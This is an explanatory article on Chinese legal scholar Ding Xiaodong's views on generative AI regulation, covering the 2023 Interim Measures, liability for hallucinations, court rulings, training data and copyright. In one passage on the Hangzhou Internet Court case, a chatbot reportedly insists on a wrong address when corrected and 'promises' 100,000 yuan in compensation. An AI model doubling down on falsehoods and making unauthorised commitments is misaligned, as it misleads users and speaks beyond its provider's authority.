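# Ding Xiaodong on regulating generative AI and China's 2023 interim measures

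## Who Ding Xiaodong is and what the 2023 rules require

Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东) is a professor of law at Renmin University of China in Beijing who writes on how the law should treat data, personal information and artificial intelligence, including generative AI systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video on request. China was among the first countries to write binding rules for such systems. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The rules cover what the services may produce, what the companies that provide them are responsible for, and what data those companies may use for training. Ding has written on all three subjects, and some of Ding's proposals differ from the rules.

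### Ding's post and writings

Ding was a professor at Renmin in January 2025, when the Chinese law journal *The Jurist* published Ding (2025), *From the Internet, Personal Information to Artificial Intelligence*. A profile that the university posted in March 2024, alongside the abstract of Ding (2024), *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright*, also lists him as deputy director of its Future Rule of Law Institute.

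Ding worked on data before turning to large models. *数据公平利用的法理反思与制度重构* (Ding, 2023), an article from that period on the fair use of data, started from the complaint that a few companies control most commercially useful data, while the individuals and small merchants who generate it can hardly use it. Ding distinguished three responses. The European Union tried to give users rights of access and use, the United States relied on market trading of personal data, and China leaned towards defining companies' ownership rights in the data they hold. Ding thought the Chinese approach would not settle the disputes, because data gains its value in aggregate, its meaning depends on the setting, and one party's use does not stop another's, which makes it hard to say who owns any particular piece. Ding instead proposed rules of conduct that vary with the relationship. Between businesses, the law should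 mostly leave matters to the market and police unfair competition. For personal data, it should look at how a company deals with individuals both separately and as a group. For data already public on a platform, it should loosen the platform's control and give merchants there limited access.

Ding's writings that bear on ChatGPT, large models or generative AI include:

- 12 March 2024, Renmin University website. The English abstract of Ding's copyright article asks whether the law should protect works that people make with ChatGPT or with Wenxin Yiyan, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu.
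- 2024, volume 42, issue 5 of *法律科学*, the law journal of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. Ding (2024), in *人工智能风险的法律规制*, an article on the legal regulation of AI risk, criticises the EU's AI Act, including its special provisions for generative AI and large models, and advises China against copying it.
- January 2025, *The Jurist*, issue 1. Ding's tort article argues that the law on compensation for harm needs to change to deal with wrongs committed through the internet, personal data and AI.

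None of these three abstracts mentions the Interim Measures. Ding argues about copyright, European legislation and tort law, so connecting those arguments to particular articles of the Chinese rules requires some inference. Ding's fairly consistent method makes this easier. Ding rejects a single ownership right in the data article, an all-or-nothing application of copyright in the copyright article, and a single scheme for every use of AI in the article on AI risk. In each case, Ding would base the law on the particular relationship or use and on what a rule is supposed to achieve there. For AI risk, this means scenario-based regulation, in which the rules for each use of AI depend on its dangers.

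### How a large model produces text, and why it invents things

A large model is an AI model that has learned from very large amounts of data and can perform many tasks. It is essentially a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. A Renmin University report on generative AI and online content, *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对*, defines a large language model as one with tens of billions of parameters or more, and gives a figure of roughly 175 billion for the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

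Engineers first train the model to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a vast quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, a program compares them with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real continuation more probable. The model learns whatever regularities help it predict, including much grammar and many facts, without anyone entering them by hand. Developers then adjust the model to make it useful. Duan, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *从 ChatGPT看生成式 AI的合规挑战与应对*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, explain that ChatGPT first learns the patterns of natural language without supervision, and its developers then fine-tune it for particular tasks. In supervised learning, they show it examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they score its answers and adjust the model towards the kind that score well.

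To answer a question, the trained model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks one of the more likely fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process doesn't look anything up unless the provider has connected the model to a search engine or a database.

This explains hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or has no basis. Suppose a user asks for a court judgment on an obscure point of tenancy law. The model has processed thousands of judgments and learned the statistical patterns of their citations, with the name of a court, a year and a case number in the right format. It can produce a citation that fits the pattern for a case that never existed. It uses the same procedure to produce correct citations, and readers can't reliably tell from the wording which ones are real.

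Some false answers simply repeat errors in the training data. Zhong Lun (2024), another Chinese law firm, points out that errors, biases and ideological positions in that data can resurface in ChatGPT's output, and that the designers' own biases or a missing filter can make things worse. Cleaning the data helps against errors the model has absorbed from its sources, but much less against the invented judgment, since every judgment in the training data may have been genuine. The firm also explains that a regulator would care because a wrong answer about medicine or law can lead someone to a decision that damages their health or property, and because unlawful content can spread and disturb public order.

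A provider (the organisation that offers the service to users) cannot read each answer before it appears, as an editor reads a newspaper article, because a chatbot composes its answers on the spot for one person. This matters for the legal argument. Filters, further training and a connection to a search engine all lower the rate of false answers, but they do not bring it to zero, and at scale even a low rate means many errors. A hypothetical service that answers ten million questions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong would give ten thousand false answers daily. Even a careful provider would therefore break a rule that demands true output, though it could comply with a rule that demands reasonable efforts towards true output.

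### From ChatGPT to the final text

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (Zhang and Zhang, 2025, *生成式人工智能的智慧监管*). Duan and colleagues report that it had more than 100 million users in under two months.

Chinese regulators already had rules to work from when they wrote the Interim Measures. The CAC's provisions on recommendation algorithms govern the software that decides what users see in a feed or search results. Its provisions on deep synthesis govern technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video, including deepfakes. Both date from 2022, according to Asian Legal Business. Lawyers were applying the deep-synthesis provisions to ChatGPT-style services before more specific rules existed, and the Interim Measures reuse mechanisms from both sets of provisions.

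On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a stricter first version for public comment (the April draft). The public had until 10 May to respond, as Zhong Lun noted in the bilingual commentary *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)*. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* for DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

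The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved the final text at an office meeting on 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed, and the order issuing it is dated 10 July. An English translation of the CAC's web page, *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), shows publication on 13 July under the names of seven agencies: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The rules took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared.

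Officials explained their reasons for the rules in a question-and-answer text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, which is posted on the Fushun government's site. They cited an instruction from the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risk. The harms they listed were false information, violations of personal information rights, weak data security and bias. They also presented the rules as a way of carrying out existing statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. As departmental rules, they rank below these statutes and rely on them for most of their penalties.

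### Who the rules cover and what providers must do

The final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), has 24 articles. It applies to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. Providers can be individuals or organisations, and they include those who offer the service through a programming interface, which lets other companies build a model into their own products. The rules do not cover a company or university that develops or uses a model without offering it to the mainland public, so a hospital that tried out a model only among its own staff would not be covered. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against it. Where the state has separate rules for using generative AI in news, film or the arts, those rules prevail.

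The providers' duties fall into these groups:

- Content: under Article 4 providers must uphold "core socialist values", keep out content that the law prohibits, act against discrimination, and take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable.
- Responsibility: Article 9 gives providers the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, along with that of a handler of personal information where such information is involved.
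- Training: Articles 7 and 8 require data from lawful sources, respect for intellectual property and personal information, efforts to raise data quality, and clear instructions and training for the people who label data.
- Users: Articles 9 to 11, 13 and 15 require a service agreement, a public statement of whom and what the service is for, measures against over-reliance by minors, protection of what users type in, a stable service and a working complaints channel.
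- Marking: Article 12 requires providers to label generated images, videos and similar content in line with the deep-synthesis provisions.
- Illegal content: under Article 14 a provider that finds some must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault by such means as retraining the model, and report to the authorities.
- Checks before and during operation: under Article 17 services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms under the recommendation-algorithm provisions (the algorithm filing), and under Article 19 any provider must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request.

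Article 14 also requires a provider that finds someone using the service for illegal activity to warn them, restrict their functions or cut them off, and to keep the records and report the matter.

Other articles are more about promoting the technology than controlling it. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and provides for supervision that is "inclusive and prudent" and graded by type of service and level of risk. Article 6 calls for shared computing power and public platforms of training data. Article 16 leaves the agencies to write the graded rules. The measures themselves contain no scale of risks, and they distinguish among public services only by adding an extra layer of requirements for those that can influence opinion.

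The Chinese government meant to follow the rules with a statute. *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (DigiChina, 2023) noted that the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a few months after ChatGPT's release that it would work towards an AI law. In May 2026 it was still working on "comprehensive legislation", according to *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (Zhang, 2026). On 30 September 2026, the legal scholar Sun Haoliang confirmed in Legal Daily's *规则转译* that China had no dedicated AI statute and that courts were deciding many new disputes under the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Supreme People's Court had issued 24 articles of guidance on how to do so on 7 September. Even where the Interim Measures apply, someone who loses money or health by trusting a false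 answer has to sue under the Civil Code, because the Measures set out a provider's duties to the regulator and contain no rule on compensation.

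## Accurate content and the provider's liability

When a chatbot gives a false answer, the regulator may ask whether the provider broke the Interim Measures, and a person who relied on the answer may ask a court for compensation. The drafters eased the provider's duty to the regulator between April and July 2023. Chinese courts have since developed much of the law on compensation, and Ding's writing is most relevant to that law.

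### How the final text relaxed the draft

Article 4 of the April draft required providers to ensure that generated content was true and accurate, and to take measures against false information. Xiao Youdan, a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Li (2023), in *Setting Guardrails for Generative AI*, that the second requirement was the key to the clause. Shi Xiaonan, a partner at the law firm Merits & Tree, told Li that regulators should consider whether they could enforce the rule, given how opaque the models are.

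Article 4 of the final text instead requires effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable. This replaces a duty to guarantee a result, whatever the reason for failure, with a duty to make reasonable efforts. A doctor has a duty of the latter kind, since he or she must treat a patient competently but does not breach that duty just because the patient fails to recover.

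The change affects what a regulator has to prove. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for filing a tax return. Under the draft, the regulator could show a breach with only the question, the answer and the correct date. Under the final text, it would also need to know what the provider had done to prevent errors and what else the provider could have done. A provider that did nothing would clearly be in breach. How much a provider must do is less clear, because the article sets no acceptable error rate and does not define "effective".

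The drafters changed the rule on responsibility for content less. Draft Article 5 made the provider responsible as the producer of whatever its product generated. Final Article 9 makes it responsible, in accordance with the law, as a "producer of online information content", a category from the CAC's existing rules on online content. A provider therefore still can't defend itself to the regulator by saying that it merely passes on a machine's output. Article 9 also requires a service agreement that sets out the rights and duties of provider and user, which gives them some room to divide responsibility by contract.

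Draft Article 15 required the provider to filter non-compliant output that it had found or users had reported. Within three months, the provider also had to retrain the model or take similar steps to stop it from generating the same thing again. Final Article 14 drops the deadline. It is stricter in requiring the provider to act promptly and report to the authorities, but it applies only to illegal content. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong tax date, would have violated draft Article 4 and so triggered the duty to retrain under draft Article 15. It would not normally trigger final Article 14, because it is not illegal content in itself.

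The law firm Zhong Lun compared the two versions and described the final duties as more restrained, with a more encouraging attitude towards the technology. That seems right for accuracy, but for illegal content the final text relaxed little beyond the timetable for retraining.

### Ding's argument about tort law

Ding's published abstracts contain a general argument about tort law, the law on compensation for harm, but no specific proposed rule for false answers from chatbots. Some of the argument's consequences for chatbots are fairly easy to infer.

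In an ordinary tort case, the claimant has to show a loss, fault by the defendant and a causal link between them. Ding's January 2025 article traces this approach to a society in which the typical wrong was intentional, small in scale and confined to the people directly involved. Ding thinks many digital wrongs are different. They may do tiny harm to each of a very large number of people, build up from many sources, arise from governing other people's activity on a large scale, or consist of exposing people to risk.

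Liability for compensation does little to prevent harms that are tiny for each user but large in total. Suppose a chatbot misstates a bank fee and 100,000 users lose 50 yuan each, a total of 5 million yuan. Hardly anyone will go to court over 50 yuan. If twenty people sue and win full compensation, the provider pays 1,000 yuan. A fix costing 1 million yuan would be well worth making for the users as a whole, but the threat of compensation would give the provider almost no reason to make it.

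Ding therefore wants tort law to serve partly as public regulation. Courts would pay less attention to the defendant's state of mind and the exact chain of causes, and more to how the law should distribute responsibility. Besides compensating for losses, they would seek reasonable deterrence and prevention, and they would consider the welfare of the whole affected group as well as the individual claimant. Ding does not think this requires abandoning the Civil Code, whose tort provisions already contain both traditional and modern elements. Ding expects objections from inside and outside tort law but believes they can be answered.

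The word "reasonable" matters because a guarantee of accuracy would penalise a provider for errors it had no practical way to prevent. Ding's approach therefore seems to fit the final Article 4 better than it fits the draft. It would also make courts look closely at whether a provider had skipped a cheap precaution that would have protected many users.

Ding's 2024 article on AI risk is more direct about who should answer for harm. Ding proposes to regulate whoever applies AI in a particular setting, or the product that contains it. The state would concentrate its regulation of AI systems and their providers on national security and major threats to public safety, and otherwise rely on self-regulation. Tort law would deal with commercial AI risks after the fact. If a clinic's dosing tool, built on a general model, recommended a dangerous dose, Ding would presumably look first to the clinic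 or the tool's maker and only then to the company behind the model. The answer is less obvious for a company that runs its own public chatbot, because it both provides the model and applies it.

### Producer, platform or manufacturer

Chinese lawyers have proposed several other answers, most of which extend an existing category to cover the provider.

The Interim Measures treat the provider as the producer of the content. The case for this is that nobody else wrote the words. The company chose the training data, adjusted the model and put it on the market, while the user may only have typed an innocent question. But unlike a newspaper, the company cannot check each answer in advance. Ding's preference for rules that depend on the use also counts against this approach, because a producer would have the same responsibility for a bedtime story as for advice on a dose of medicine, unless courts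 varied the standard of care.

Others compare the provider to a platform. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, a platform that hosts users' posts can avoid liability if it acts once an injured person notifies it. The legal scholar Xiong Qi has argued for extending this protection, known as the safe harbour, to AI providers in copyright disputes. The comparison works reasonably well when a user deliberately prompts a model to produce defamatory text, because that user resembles someone who posts a libel. It works much less well for a spontaneous hallucination, because there is no third person to blame. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang pointed out in Legal Daily that there may also be nothing to take down, since the platform does not store the text before the model generates it and the victim has no link to report.

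Another weakness of a notice rule, which follows from Ding's argument, is that it depends on victims noticing the harm and caring enough to complain. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal will probably complain, but most of the 100,000 users who each lost 50 yuan won't. The provider could then stay within the safe harbour while the losses continued.

Product liability would solve that problem more directly, because the maker of a defective product is liable whether or not it was careless. An article from around 2020, *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, argued that AI is a product and that its designers should be liable without fault. It also proposed that designers should have to prove their design was not defective, because victims would find a defect hard to prove. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, an article on the design of a future AI law, proposes liability without fault only for high-risk AI.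 For limited-risk AI, the law would presume fault unless the defendant disproved it. Claimants would have to prove fault only for low-risk AI.

Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, opposes both the expansion of product liability and any strict liability that rests only on the label "high-risk". Wu argues that the law must distinguish legal risk from mere danger, and that fault allows a court to assess what each party did. Ding would probably favor product liability for a car or a medical device, since Ding's 2024 article proposes to regulate the product that contains the AI. Ding seems less likely to accept the same rule for every use of a general chatbot. The tests for a defect would also be hard to apply. A model that answers 999 questions out of 1,000 correctly may be working as well as anyone knows how to make it work, and it is unclear whether the one wrong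 answer is a defect or a normal limitation.

### The Hangzhou case

The Hangzhou Internet Court had to choose among these approaches in a case that began in June 2025, when a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and it gave a wrong address for a campus. Song Haiyan and Wang Mo (2026) recount in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* that the chatbot kept affirming the answer when the user tried to correct it. According to Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, the chatbot then "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that had developed and operated the service.

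The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Liang dates the ruling to January 2026, but CTILS (2026) dates it to December 2025.

The "promise" did not bind the company. An AI system is not a person in Chinese law and cannot make a legally binding statement of its own, and the company had not used the chatbot to announce an offer on its behalf. The court might well have decided differently if a shop had deliberately let a chatbot quote prices and accept orders.

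On the false address, the court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, and applied fault liability. CTILS reports that the company had used technical measures common in the industry to improve accuracy and had warned users that the output might be wrong, which the court considered reasonable care. The court also found no adequate proof that the wrong address had caused the user an actual loss.

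If the April draft had become law and the court had accepted the draft's duty of accuracy as the test of fault, the wrong address would have been a breach in itself, and the warnings and technical measures would not have helped the company. But the user would probably still have lost, or at most recovered a small sum, because a claimant must also prove loss and causation. The "promise" would still have failed for the same reasons.

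The stricter duty would change the outcome for a user who could prove a loss. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong application deadline, costing the user a non-refundable fee of 5,000 yuan. Under the Hangzhou court's approach, a provider that took the usual precautions and gave clear warnings would owe nothing. If the test of fault were a guarantee of accuracy, the provider would probably owe 5,000 yuan. That would still depend on how the courts used the rule, because a duty to the regulator doesn't automatically give users a right to compensation.

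On Ding's view, the court could be criticized for relying on measures common in the industry. If every company omits the same cheap safeguard, the industry standard will not deter any of them from doing so. A court that followed Ding would consider what the provider could reasonably have done as well as what its competitors did.

### The Supreme People's Court's rules

Courts elsewhere did not have to follow the Hangzhou ruling. People's Court Daily (2026), in *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, reports another hallucination case, in which a court held the provider liable after a model generated false criminal charges. In 2025, the Supreme People's Court set up a group to draft guidance on such disputes. The group studied decided cases, foreign law and questions from judges, and consulted local courts, companies, scholars and government departments. The Supreme People's Court issued the resulting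 Opinions on AI disputes on 7 September 2026.

Under Article 3, a court should base liability on fault unless a statute expressly provides for liability without fault or for a presumption of fault. To decide whether someone was at fault, the judge should consider the setting in which the AI operated, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how serious and widespread the risks were. The judge should also consider what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the result. This answers part of the objection to the Hangzhou ruling, because a court can consider what was possible as well as what was customary.

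Article 7 applies a notice rule to generated content that violates personality rights, such as reputation and privacy. The injured person must send the provider preliminary evidence and proof of identity. If the provider then fails to take prompt measures, such as stopping the model from generating the content, it is liable for the resulting harm. A user who maliciously prompts a model to produce harmful content is also liable. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained the notice rule to CCTV News in *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026). He said that a provider can't foresee everything users will type and that there is too much output to check piece by piece in advance, but that the provider can act after a notice.

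The notice rule has a significant exception. Members of the court's adjudication committee, its senior decision-making body, said that courts might apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code where a provider ignored an obvious infringement. That article makes a network service provider share liability with a user if it knew or should have known of the user's infringement and did not act, even without a notice. The Opinions have no separate article on this exception, so its scope for AI services is still uncertain.

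The Opinions deal separately with AI products such as self-driving cars. According to Sun, courts deciding whether such a product is defective should consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn and the user's degree of control. Generative AI mainly outputs information, so Sun reads the Opinions as leaving it under fault liability in principle. A medical or financial service would owe more care than a general chatbot, but the claimant would still have to prove fault.

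Much of this is close to Ding's position. Liability varies with the use, and the factors in Article 3 concern prevention more than anyone's state of mind. The adjudication committee also wanted judges to restrain companies' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety, which is very close to Ding's idea of tort law as a form of governance. Article 8 of the Opinions also gives victims of personality-rights violations a preventive remedy. A court can order an AI provider to act quickly where waiting for a full trial would cause harm that is hard to repair (China Youth Daily, 2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*).

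The main disagreement concerns harm that is small for each person. Article 7 starts from an individual complaint, and Article 3 keeps the ordinary structure of an individual claim. Xu (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, would limit the provider's liability further, arguing that damages should be modest because the provider is only negligent and a false statement in a private chat usually reaches few people. Xu would exclude losses from what people later do with the text, and would have the provider send a correction to users who had seen it. The correction seems a sensible remedy for a group, and Ding might well welcome it. Modest damages are harder to reconcile with deterrence when few victims sue.

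False statements about identifiable people may fall under a stricter rule. The Personal Information Protection Law presumes that an organisation handling personal information was at fault, and Article 9 of the Interim Measures treats a provider as a personal information handler where such information is involved. Zhu (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, argues for presumed fault when a personal information handler is responsible for the false information, and ordinary fault in other cases. Article 3 of the Opinions is compatible with this approach, but Article 7 makes the provider's liability depend on its response to a notice. Courts will have to decide which rule applies when a chatbot falsely reports that a real person has a conviction and that person has not yet complained.

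Proof may matter as much as the formal standard, because a user rarely has access to the records that would show whether a provider was careless. Sun notes that, under the Opinions, a court may presume that a claimant's allegation is true if the party controlling the relevant electronic data refuses to produce it without good reason. In the Hangzhou dispute, such a rule could have helped the user challenge the company's account of its safeguards, but not prove a loss.

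## Training data and copyright in what the model produces

Whether a provider took reasonable care depends partly on the data it used to train the model. Article 7 of the Interim Measures governs that data, both for initial training and for later adjustments. In the 2023 article, Ding considers who should be able to use data. In the copyright article, Ding makes ownership of a model's output depend on whether the company could use other people's works for free.

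### What Article 7 requires

Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use data and underlying models from lawful sources. To use personal information, they need the person's consent or another basis recognised by a statute or administrative regulation. They must also take effective measures to improve the data's quality and make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

The April draft was stricter about quality, requiring a provider to be able to guarantee that its data had those four properties. No company could honestly have guaranteed this, because a training set contains novels, advertisements, outdated medical advice and newspapers that contradict each other. The four properties also conflict to some extent, since adding ten more accounts of the same event makes the data more diverse and probably adds some errors. The final text replaced the guarantee with a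 duty to make an effort, as it did for the accuracy of output, so a false statement in the data no longer proves a breach.

The draft measures required training data to be free of content that infringes intellectual property rights, while the final text forbids the provider to infringe anyone's intellectual property rights. Neither version settles whether a company infringes copyright when it copies a lawfully published novel into its training set without permission, so a court has to decide that question under the Copyright Law.

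### The security standard

The phrase "effective measures" gives engineers little guidance. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes technical standards as a third layer of the Chinese system, alongside statutes and administrative measures. Much of the practical detail on training data is in these standards. The national committee for cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, issued its first security requirements for generative AI services, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T standards are recommended, but providers use these requirements to prepare for the security assessment under Article 17.

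TC260-003 barred providers from using a source if more than 5% of its content was unlawful or harmful. The consultation draft of the national standard kept this threshold. According to the English translation in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), providers had to assess a source before collecting data from it and check the collected data again before training.

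The threshold determines only whether a provider may use a source. A provider may use an online forum with a million posts if 40,000 are unlawful, but it must still filter out the unlawful posts. If 60,000 are unlawful, it must leave out the whole forum, including the 940,000 harmless posts. The draft's list of unlawful and harmful content includes incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and infringement of intellectual property, so a site consisting mostly of pirated novels would presumably fail the test.

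The draft also required providers to document where their data came from. They needed a licence for open-source data, a contract for purchased data, and collection records for data they gathered themselves. They could train on what users typed in only if they had a record of authorisation and offered an easy way to opt out, for example within four clicks of the main screen. Before training, they had to identify the main intellectual property risks and exclude data in which they found infringement. The draft only recommended publishing a summary of the copyright-related data.

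Law.asia's *Shape of China's AI regulations and prospects* lists the security of data sources, content and annotation among providers' compliance obligations. These three items closely match the headings of the draft standard, which suggests that lawyers do not treat it as optional in practice.

### Public data

Ding compares data on public web pages to the trees in someone's front garden. Passers-by enjoy them without paying, and the owner loses nothing. Ding therefore thinks the law should tolerate and even encourage much of this free-riding. Platforms could still protect public data by technical means, such as a robots file that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit.

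Chinese courts have been more protective of platforms' data. Ding cites three well-known cases in which Sina Weibo, Dianping and Taobao won against companies that had taken their data, under the law against unfair competition. Ding would apply that law cautiously and concentrate on abuse of market power. Lawyers at Han Kun write in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (Ye, Zhao and Lu, 2026) that large-scale scraping may be unfair competition if it effectively replaces the original platform's service, disrupts competition or dishonestly free-rides on the platform's data.

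Ding could probably accept the point about replacement. A chatbot that reproduces a restaurant site's reviews may take away its visitors, while a model that uses the reviews only to learn how people write about food does the site much less harm. Ding's position is harder to reconcile with the draft security standard, which prohibited providers from collecting anything that a robots file excluded, whatever the platform's reason. Ding mentions such files as a defence against malicious crawling, but this rule would let a large platform shut out every AI developer, including those that did it no harm.

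The Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions also protect data that AI developers have lawfully collected, created, bought or licensed. In *三个案例再看人工智能应用的法律"红线"*, People's Daily Online (2026) gives the example of a company that spent nearly three years building a set of voice recordings, then found part of it available for download on another company's website. Ding would probably resolve such a dispute by asking whether the second company had competed unfairly, which does not require deciding who owns each recording.

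### Personal information

The Personal Information Protection Law allows organisations to process information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person refuses. Article 6 of the Opinions applies this rule to training, so an AI company generally does not need to ask each person whose public posts it uses. It still needs consent where the use would have a major effect on someone's rights, as People's Court Daily reports.

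Faces and voices are more difficult, because the law treats biometric information as sensitive and requires separate consent for it. In *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, the intellectual property lawyer You Yunting (2026) sets out two readings. Either every recognisable face counts as sensitive, or an everyday photograph becomes sensitive only when someone uses it for a purpose such as identifying the person. You Yunting thinks the court favours the second reading but could not say so openly because the statute is so strict, and therefore expects companies to keep their training data opaque. Blocking requests for pictures of celebrities doesn't solve the problem, in the lawyer's view, because the model can still have learned to match faces with names.

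The Opinions are clearer about imitation. Under Article 4, anyone who trains a system on a person's voice without consent and uses it to generate a recognisable copy of that voice infringes that person's rights.

Ding's 2023 article supports fairly loose rules on data collection because AI depends heavily on training data, and Ding doubts that requiring individual consent does enough good to justify the data it excludes. Ding cites an estimate that a person's age, sex and location together sell for about $0.0005, so hardly anyone has a reason to bargain over them. Ding would, however, closely examine whether a company's use of the data benefits the people concerned. The company would owe them a duty of care and diligence because it knows so much more than they do.

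Ding also wants to protect people as a group. One option is to include professionals who represent ordinary users in companies' decision-making. Another is a public trust, in which the company can use and trade the data but the state owns it and has the final say over how it is managed. Ding is sceptical about direct votes, since Facebook once asked its more than a billion users to vote on its privacy policy and received just over 500,000 votes.

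Article 6 takes a similar approach to data collection, but it relies on individuals to refuse and has nothing comparable to Ding's group safeguards. Ding's doubts about consent seem to apply here too, since a person who doesn't know that a company is training on an old post is unlikely to object.

### Copyrighted works as training data

Fair use is any use of a copyrighted work that the law allows without permission or payment. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) notes that unlicensed training is legally risky because Chinese copyright law has no exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The Han Kun lawyers think a court could well find that loading works onto a server and storing them for training infringes the right of reproduction.

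The Supreme People's Court considered whether training is fair use when preparing its Opinions, but left the question open. Its explanatory text gives the arguments on each side, as An Ranran (2026) reports in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*. Supporters of fair use say that training resembles human learning, does not interfere with the normal use of a work and usually does not reproduce it. They also say that the works belong to so many people that asking each of them would be extremely expensive. Opponents reply that a model sometimes does reproduce a work or generate a competing one, that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment, and that the existing fair use rules cannot accommodate training.

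The opponents seem to have the better reading of current law, though the argument about cost is a good reason to change it. Hu Kaizhong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued in July 2026 that most AI training in China does not qualify as fair use (MLex, *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate*, 2026).

Li An, in *机器学习的版权规则*, proposes different rules for different kinds of training. Training that doesn't use a work's expression would not infringe. Learning from the expression of authors in general would be fair use, unless an author had reserved the right. Research would also be fair use. A company would need permission to train a model to imitate a particular author.

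The Opinions make it easier to find out what a company trained its model on. A copyright owner first has to show that the AI generated the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence of its data sources, its training process and how the model operates. Judge Li Jian told China Youth Daily that only the developer can obtain this evidence. The rule doesn't help an author whose books were used to train a model if the model's output never recognisably reproduces their text or style.

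### Ding's link between training and output

In the copyright article, Ding argues that the legal treatment of AI-generated works should depend on whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. If it is, the outputs should be in the public domain, where anyone may copy them, though unfair competition law or a special right created for the purpose could still give them some protection. If it is not, AI companies should receive the economic rights of copyright in the outputs, such as the right to license copies.

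There are two plausible reasons to link the questions. One is that a company that uses everyone's work freely should, in fairness, let everyone do the same with its model's output. The other is that a company that has to buy licences has higher costs, which exclusive rights in the output would help it recover.

Suppose a tea shop makes a poster with an image model trained on 10 million illustrations, and a rival shop copies the poster. If the training was fair use, the AI company paid the illustrators nothing and the rival may copy. The extra protection would presumably matter only in cases such as a competitor downloading millions of the model's images to sell as its own. If the AI company instead had to buy licences at 10 yuan per illustration, it would pay 100 million yuan and hold the economic rights in the poster. It could then stop the rival, or transfer the rights to the tea shop so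 that the shop could stop the rival itself.

The fairness argument works reasonably well between the company and the public, but it leaves out the illustrators. Under Ding's proposal, if training is fair use, they earn nothing and have to compete with images that anyone may copy. If the company licenses their work, for example because they defeated fair use in court, they earn 10 yuan per illustration, but the company gains exclusive rights in an unlimited number of new pictures that compete with theirs.

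The incentive argument has a similar problem. In *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现*, Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026), also at Renmin University, argue that copyright law only needs to keep the AI industry operating normally, and that extra incentives for AI would discourage individual creators. In the example, the company already charges for using the model and does not obviously need to own the tea shop's poster too.

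The link is also hard to apply if the law treats different kinds of training differently. Under Li An's rules, the same model could have learned from some illustrations as fair use and from others under licence, and nobody could tell from the poster which rule should govern it. A company that needed licences but never bought them should presumably not receive the economic rights, because it would then profit from its own infringement.

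Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University, has proposed a safe harbour for training, with compensation for copyright owners afterwards. This would avoid 10 million separate negotiations and still pay the illustrators. Their payment would not depend on who owns the poster, which could remain free to copy. Working out how much each illustrator should get would be difficult, because it would require good records of the training data and an agreed way of valuing each contribution.

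### The "romantic author"

Ding's willingness to give rights to a company depends on a broader criticism of the "romantic author" theory of copyright, which holds that a work expresses the creativity of an individual human mind. Under that theory, a court must first decide whether a person or a machine created the poster, and copyright applies in full or not at all. Ding thinks the theory was already questionable before AI and is even less tenable now. Chinese law gives this criticism some support because it already recognises companies and other organisations as authors.

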